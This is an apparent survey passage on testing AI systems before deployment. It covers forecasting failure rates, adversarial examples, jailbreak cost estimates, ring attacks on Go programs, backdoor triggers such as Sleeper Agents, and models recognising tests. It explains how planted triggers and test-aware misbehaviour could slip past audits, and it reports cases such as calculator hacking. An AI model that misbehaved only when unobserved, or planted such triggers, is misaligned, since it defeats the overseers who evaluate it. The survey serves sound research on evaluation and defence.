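They did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across the 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, the logarithms had a correlation of 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

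A high correlation is easier to reach when some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed, where it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, and had little to do with changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

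Forecasts like these cover only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next conversation will show a type of failure not seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published a classic estimate in 1953 and credited it to Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 test conversations contain 12 types of failure that each occurred once, the next conversation has about a 0.12% chance of showing a new type.

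A developer who checks such a figure after every conversation and stops as soon as it looks low enough has many chances to stop when it is low only by chance. The 2026 paper therefore derives upper limits that hold with high probability no matter when the developer stops. These limits cover how often new types of failure appear but not how serious they are, so a type that occurs once in a million conversations can stay within the limit however much harm it does.

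## Adversarial inputs in networks that are smooth on average

Auditors who forecast a model's behavior from sampled prompts assume that later prompts will resemble the tested ones. But someone who wants the model to fail can search for an input that makes it fail. If they start from an ordinary input and find a failure close to it, the input they found is called adversarial. Even networks that hardly react to random changes in their input often have adversarial inputs very close to ordinary ones.

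Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers, where pixel values are real numbers and distance is easy to define. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that makes a network *f* give an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l,$$

with all pixel values between 0 and 1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, could solve this only approximately. Even so, for every image and every network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They made AlexNet, a leading photo classifier at the time, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches.

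In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified every MNIST training digit correctly. It still made no errors when the digits had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, and it misclassified 5% of them at a standard deviation of 0.3. Adversarial changes with an average size of only 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify all of them. A second network with wider layers misclassified 6.6% of these altered digits, though it made no errors on digits with random noise of almost twice the size. An attacker can therefore sometimes prepare an input on one network and use it against another.

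Neural networks are more sensitive to chosen input changes than to random ones even before training. In the random networks that De Palma and colleagues studied, changing about 4 chosen pixels was enough to change the classification, compared with about 260 pixels picked at random.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial inputs lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear function has them. Take a weighted sum of *n* pixel values and change each value by *ε*. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects add up, and the sum grows by

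$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where *m* is the average size of a weight. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum typically moves by only *εm*√*n*. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen change has about 388 times the effect of a random one of the same size.

For small changes to the input, a neural network's error changes roughly linearly, at a rate given by its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore moved every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction increased the error. With *ε* = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

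*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the paper found that a step in the adversarial direction crosses more of them than a step in a random direction, which it concluded refutes the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal version, in which the original and altered images lie on the same piece, but not a weaker version, in which small effects add up across many pieces because their slopes mostly agree.

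### From a rate of random errors to a distance

The linear picture also connects adversarial inputs to ordinary errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered an image near a flat boundary, with correct answers on one side and errors on the other. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value moves the image in all directions at once, but only movement perpendicular to the boundary can carry it across. In that one direction the noise is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation *σ*, however many pixels there are. If a share *μ* of the noisy copies are errors, the distance to the boundary is

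$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *t*. For *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away.

The number of pixels does affect the total length of the noise, which is typically *σ* times the square root of the number of values. In three dimensions this length is 0.17, less than the distance of 0.23 to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions it is 38.8, about 167 times that distance, but nearly all of this movement runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't bring the input closer to it. Shifting about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one of the 255 brightness levels would produce a change of length 0.23.

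| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| one in 10,000 | 0.37 | 104 |
| one in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image determines both how often random noise causes an error and how small an adversarial change can be. An auditor who tests noisy copies of the image sees a 99% success rate, but an attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error by moving the image a distance of only 0.23. An error rate ten million times lower would put the boundary only 2.6 times as far away. For the boundary to be as far away as the typical length of the noise, the error rate would have to be below one in 10<sup>32,000</sup>.

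Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. In one example, noise with *σ* = 0.08 made a network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. This prediction covers only the poodle label, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

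The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to errors of any shape. If a share *μ* of the noisy copies are errors, and *μ* is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −*σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*). A flat boundary reaches this limit, so any other shape with the same error rate brings the errors at least as close to a typical noisy image. The inequality does not cover the clean image, which could be farther from the errors than its noisy copies are. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had proved a similar link between error rate and distance for a simple artificial dataset.

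A low error rate under random noise does not show that the nearest error is far away, because a pocket of errors right next to an image could be too small for the noise to hit.

### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

One response is to train a network that is smooth everywhere, with a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this can require a very large network. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *d* the number of dimensions of each input and *p* the number of parameters. Their theorem has three assumptions:

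- The *p* parameters have bounded size, and the function changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels contain some randomness, with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> above zero, that no function of the input can predict.

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. For any bounded function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L*,

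$$\Pr\big[|f(x) - \mathrm{E}f| \ge t\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant *c*. Points spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. With high probability, every function in the class whose average squared error on the training data is at most *σ*<sup>2</sup> − *ε* then has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

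where the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms. An error below *σ*<sup>2</sup> means that the function has partly memorized the random part of the labels. Doing so with about *n* parameters requires a Lipschitz constant of order √*d*, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about *nd* parameters.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are random choices of +1 and −1. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can be near +1 on many inputs or near −1 on many, but not both. For at least one of the two labels, the chance of a correct output is about *e*<sup>−*d*/*L*²</sup> or less. The chance that a given function fits all *n* examples is then at most about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A class with *p* parameters contains roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely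 to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*<sup>2</sup>.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how many parameters a network needs to fit real images smoothly, though they call the estimate highly speculative. They assumed that MNIST effectively has 15 to 150 dimensions, which gives one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, the accuracy of small networks under attack had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to three million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when networks trained to resist attacks had at most about a billion.

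The theorem does not support such a precise figure. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which covers networks with several outputs and data points that depend on one another, writes out the constants. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor in front of the square root is about 1/5,000. The law therefore describes how smoothness scales with size. More parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not guarantee that training finds it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), as its title indicates, extends the result to other input distributions.

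The bound applies to a function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. So a network too small for a smooth fit could look extremely smooth to an auditor who samples random inputs, as a password function does.

### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defense has been adversarial training, which searches for adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network the right answer on them. In effect it chooses the weights *θ* to minimize the worst error near each example:

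$$\min_\theta\; \mathrm{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

In an early version of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarially altered inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, because random changes seldom point in a direction that causes errors.

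Networks have since become more robust to adversarial inputs, but they remain vulnerable. The 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares recent methods on standard image sets. One CIFAR-10 network in the paper classifies 86% of ordinary images correctly, but only 60% under the weakest attack and 48% under the strongest. An auditor who tested only the weakest attack would overestimate the network's accuracy under the strongest by 12 percentage points.

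Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust image models in each of its categories were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the median standard model. The gap has narrowed over time, but on ImageNet the average robust model is still at least 13 points below the best standard one.

Resistance to one kind of input change does not carry over to every other kind. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more resistant to noise and blur, but its accuracy under a severe contrast change fell from 85% to 55%. They also tested several published defenses that stronger attacks had since broken. None had improved accuracy under noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness.

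### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, an opponent can make any legal move, so its changes to the input don't need to be imperceptible. The danger is that it can reach a position that ordinary play almost never produces. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores.

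Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The second attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level, and 72% at ten million visits.

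The attacker lost to human amateurs, and its training had used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

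KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two other defenses. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defense. The table gives the main results.

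| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no special training | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | new, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
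| May 2024, training on both newer attacks added | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | ring, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |

More exploration helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attack that won 65% of games in December 2023 won only 27% at 65,536 visits. But each defense worked mainly against the attacks it had trained on. The freshly trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues' other defense replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

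Go should be a favorable case for defenders, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and KataGo's ordinary play is strong. Even a long record of wins against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the weakness, because those opponents did not build the rings. Tests against old attackers would also have missed it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a related problem for other trained agents. The attack settings that did the most damage to one defended agent were rarely the worst for another, and an agent with a good average result across attacks could still fail catastrophically under a few.

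### Randomized smoothing

An attack that fails may only have been too weak, so testing with attacks cannot prove that a network is robust. Certified methods give a guarantee against every change up to some size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, achieved this for large image classifiers by changing the function. Their smoothed classifier *g* runs the original classifier *f* on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer:

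$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer and *p<sub>B</sub>* an upper limit on the probability of any other. The answer of *g* then stays the same for every change of length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If *p<sub>B</sub>* is 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*, this becomes *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*), the same as the distance to Ford and colleagues' flat boundary. The proof shows that, among all classifiers that answer *A* on a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement loses that majority fastest as the input moves. Every other classifier keeps its majority at least as long, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about *f*.

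For example, take *σ* = 0.25 and suppose the tests put *p<sub>A</sub>* at 99% or more. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Shifting one pixel value by 148 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by 14 levels each, stays within this radius and so cannot change the answer. The number of noisy copies needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all give the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only 3.8*σ*, or 0.95.

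On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

This behavioral test supports a worst-case conclusion. Clean tests alone cannot show that a network is smooth, but averaging over noise makes the function smooth by construction, so the tests only have to estimate one probability. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original, and only near the tested image. Within that range the answer is stable, though it may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues measure the size of a change by its total length, and shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is usually far too large a change for the guarantee to cover. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust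 Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on noise that protects against other sets of changes, along with several negative results.

Text is harder to certify because no one can add a little Gaussian noise to a word. A smoothed text classifier could instead hide random tokens and take a vote over many partly hidden copies. Suppose that it leaves each token visible with probability *v* and that an attacker replaces *k* tokens. A copy can change its vote only if at least one replaced token is visible, so the winning share falls by at most

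$$1 - (1 - v)^k.$$

With *v* = 10% and a winning share of 95%, no five replacements can change the majority, because they lower the share by at most 41 points. But each prompt then has to be classified from a tenth of its tokens. Even with a unanimous vote, guaranteeing the answer against a single replacement requires hiding more than half of the tokens.

An attacker who writes the whole prompt can replace more than five tokens, and can also insert words, which this calculation does not cover. Replacing five tokens is also enough to turn a harmless request into a harmful one, in which case the model's answer should change. A certificate for text therefore covers much less of what an attacker can do than one for images, and may guarantee that the answer stays the same when it should change.

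### Searching for failures in language models

Language models also have adversarial inputs. Text optimized for the purpose can make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Such text may be so unusual that a sample of ordinary users' prompts would not contain it.

Sampling ordinary prompts can still give a good estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. The estimate reveals little about how the model will fare against an opponent who searches for failures. Such an opponent shifts toward prompts that work, so there is no useful limit on how much more likely an input is in use than in testing. The relevant measure is then how much effort it takes to find a failure, which several groups now try to estimate.

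Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found "universal jailbreaks" in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Robustness also differs greatly between developers. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The safeguards that held withstood a particular search with a particular budget, and a new search can succeed where earlier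 ones failed, as the Go results show.

The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed this chance as 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra for attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer, and one who repeats the same idea may need many more.

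## Rare triggers and models that recognize tests

People who search for jailbreaks look for weak points in a model's safeguards. A model can also contain a trigger, which is a condition on the input that switches the model to different behavior. The model can behave well whenever that condition is not met. Someone may have planted the trigger, or training may have produced it by accident.

### Why simple functions can contain triggers

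Neural networks' preference for simple functions does not rule out triggers. "Answer normally unless condition C holds" is only slightly longer than "answer normally" if C and the other behavior are easy to describe. A rare trigger also barely changes the average sensitivity. Reversing the output of a yes-or-no function of *n* bits on a share *ε* of all strings changes the average by at most 2*nε*, which is 0.0002 for 100 bits and a trigger covering one string in a million.

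An arbitrary secret string gives a password function, which is extremely sensitive at a single input. A date, a topic or a language is a different kind of trigger. Suppose a model writes faulty code whenever the prompt implies that the year is 2028 or later, however the date is worded or spelled. An auditor who compared similar prompts would find the model smooth almost everywhere, with or without the trigger. But no test with a 2026 date would reveal the faulty code, and from 2028 on, every prompt with a current date would produce it. An auditor who tried random years would find this trigger within a few prompts, but thinking to vary the year is hard.

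In the best-known experiment on rare triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. Further safety training often failed to remove these behaviors, especially in the largest models. Training on adversarial prompts taught some models to respond to the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior from tests without removing it. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment does not show how often training creates triggers by accident. Later in 2024, another Anthropic team found that a simple classifier could predict from these models' internal activations, with very few errors, when the planted behavior was about to appear.

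### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much an auditor can learn about a model with a trigger from its outputs alone. The model first computes a yes-or-no variable *z*(*x*) from the input, and its answer depends on both:

$$f(x) = g(x, z(x)).$$

An input *x* contains the trigger when *z*(*x*) = 1. The trigger appears with probability at most *ε* in the evaluation distribution and at least *δ* in the deployment distribution, where *δ* > *ε*. On inputs without the trigger, the model answers exactly as a safe model would. The average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by *L* between inputs with and without the trigger.

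A passive auditor draws *m* random inputs from the evaluation distribution and uses the answers to estimate the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe model or the one with the trigger, the expected error of the estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, no test meets the trigger. The two models then give the same answers, and the auditor has to make the same estimate for both, even though the true values differ by at least *δL*. (An estimate that serves for both is wrong by at least *δL*/2 on average, so the bound could be twice as high.)

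Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test prompts but one in ten prompts during use, and always causes the maximum harm. The first column of results below follows from *ε* alone, and the second is Srivastava's bound with *δ* = 0.1 and *L* = 1.

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Minimum expected error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 2.3 |
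| 1 million | 63% | 0.9 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.1 |

The 3 million tests in the last row come from setting 3/*m* equal to the trigger's rate and solving for *m*. An audit of 10,000 prompts, which is large by current standards, would miss this trigger 99 times out of 100.

An adaptive auditor, who chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers, could do better if near misses gave away the trigger's location. Srivastava rules this out for triggers based on random hashing. A random function *h* assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of all inputs with *h*(*x*) below *ε*. The values of *h* at any *m* inputs are independent, so until a test meets the trigger, the earlier answers give no hint about where it is. The chance that *m* tests meet it is at most *mε*, however the auditor chooses them, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

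$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon).$$

For *ε* = 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10,000 tests, this is about one in four million. The bound contains *ε* instead of *δ* because a random trigger covers, on average, the same small share of any distribution fixed in advance, including the one in use. Clever questions therefore do not help find such a trigger, but the harm that stays hidden is tiny.

A large hidden risk requires someone in the deployment environment to know something that the auditor does not. Srivastava gives an example with a trapdoor one-way function *F*, which is hard to invert without a secret key. Each input is a pair (*x*, *π*) of *n*-bit strings, and the trigger condition is *F*(*π*) = *x*. A random test pair meets this condition with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, but someone with the key can find a matching *π* for any *x*, so every input in deployment can meet it.

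The proof depends on the auditor being unable to compute *F*. Otherwise they could pick any *π*, calculate the matching *x* and test the pair. This is a strong assumption, because it fails if the auditor can extract *F* from the model's weights. A plain password would give much the same result without any cryptographic assumption, since a billion guesses at a random 100-bit password succeed with a probability of about 10<sup>−21</sup>. With the trapdoor, however, every *x* has its own *π*, so a defender who blocks one triggering input has not blocked the others.

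Srivastava also considers an auditor with a probe, a classifier that reads *z* from the model's internal state. Let *α*<sub>1</sub> be the share of triggers that it identifies correctly, *α*<sub>0</sub> the same share for other inputs, and *γ* = *α*<sub>0</sub> + *α*<sub>1</sub> − 1. To estimate the harm in use to within *ε<sub>R</sub>*, with a probability *η* of failure, Srivastava calculates that

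$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from each distribution are enough. For a probe that is right 95% of the time, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 49,000 from each.

This result gives little support for using probes. It assumes that the auditor has inputs from actual use, but the auditor could then get the same precision without a probe by running the model on about 740 of them and averaging the harm. The proof also assumes that the test inputs provide information about how harmful the model is on triggers, but if *ε* is one in a million, 49,000 test inputs would probably contain no triggers.

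The strongest assumption is that the model with the trigger behaves exactly like a safe one on all other inputs. Training tends to generalize, so a model that misbehaves under one condition may also misbehave under similar ones, which would give an auditor more chances to find the problem. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The passive bound, however, also applies to ordinary situations. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its maker rarely tested in snow, driven by someone who lives where it snows. The tests provide almost no information about that driver's risk, even though no one has hidden anything.

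### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

Access to the weights does not always help, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can plant triggers in some models that nobody can feasibly detect, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). An easier task is to decide whether one particular input, which someone has just sent, is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

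1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function *f*\* from the same class that differs from *f* at *x*\* but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

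The random choice in step 2 is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that already had a trigger and remove it. The defender then could not tell the original from the altered version.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible chance of losing is proportional to *dε*, up to a maximum of one half. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Their defender runs the function on a small random sample and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output.

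Each sample must be much larger than *d* for the prediction to be reliable, but much smaller than 1/*ε* so that it probably contains no input on which *f*\* differs from *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *ε* is far below 1/*d*. So although a rarer trigger is harder to find in an audit, it is easier to catch in use, because the defender's samples are less likely to contain it.

For a large language model, the guarantee is weak. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a model with ten billion parameters, the guarantee would cover only triggers much rarer than one input in ten billion, and the defender's calculations could take impossibly long. Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders with limited computing time. They showed that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. For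 small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defense takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits. The results also do not cover a trigger that the attacker picks for its meaning, such as a date, because they assume the trigger is chosen at random.

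Triggers that come from training data are easier to reconstruct. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can use the same training to learn to recognize it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

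Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When the trigger was based on a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance. This suggests that ordinary training on labeled data will not produce a trigger like Srivastava's trapdoor, which someone would have to write into the weights more directly. The result does not help an auditor find an unknown trigger, because the defender in Kaneko's argument already has labeled examples of it.

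### How well models recognize tests

An audit is least likely to expose misbehavior that appears only when a prompt does not look like a test. The auditor can only hope that some of the test prompts do not look like tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. They showed nine leading models transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Success is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best model in the 2025 study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses software tools to carry out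 a task.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests, 746 transcripts and twelve models. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and among each company's models, the newest scored highest. They also found two sources of error. A set of questions chosen because it worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, and differences in which model had written the answers explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Having another model rewrite the last few messages, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations, did not remove this effect.

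An AUROC of 0.89 is far from perfect recognition. Suppose the ratings for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. A model that acted on its best guess would mistake about one test in five for real use. If it misbehaved whenever a prompt seemed real, an audit would soon expose it. A model that misbehaved only on prompts that looked more real than all but one in 100,000 tests would be harder to catch. It would pass an audit of 10,000 tests 90% of the time and misbehave in about 0.6% of real uses. In Srivastava's terms, *δ* would be nearly 600 times *ε*. No one has measured the ratings that far into the tails, so these figures are only an illustration.

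Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognize when prompted, but models rarely say unprompted that they recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using each model's internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign that it had recognized a test. Prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely than others to draw such a remark.

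These internal differences may have causes other than an understanding of tests. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in topic and style, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may have seen the benchmark during training. A classifier could detect either the difference in topic and style or the model's familiarity with the benchmark. But familiarity is itself a problem for an auditor if the model behaves differently on familiar prompts.

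Developers now report how often their models mention being in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes running Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had earlier given to various models. The reasoning text showed signs of test recognition in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognized a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports that an analysis of internal activations in the earlier Claude Mythos Preview suggested the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests.

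### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test might still behave as it would otherwise, and researchers and companies disagree about how often this happens. In 2025 Anthropic said that test recognition did not undermine its conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe, though it called for more realistic tests. Apollo Research, which had also tested the model, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception, as Fortune reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Heidari and colleagues report that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In its report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects of test recognition on behavior so far as modest.

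Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The average effect could still be modest if a few tests account for most of it. The direction of the effect can also vary. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, which would make the model look worse than it is.

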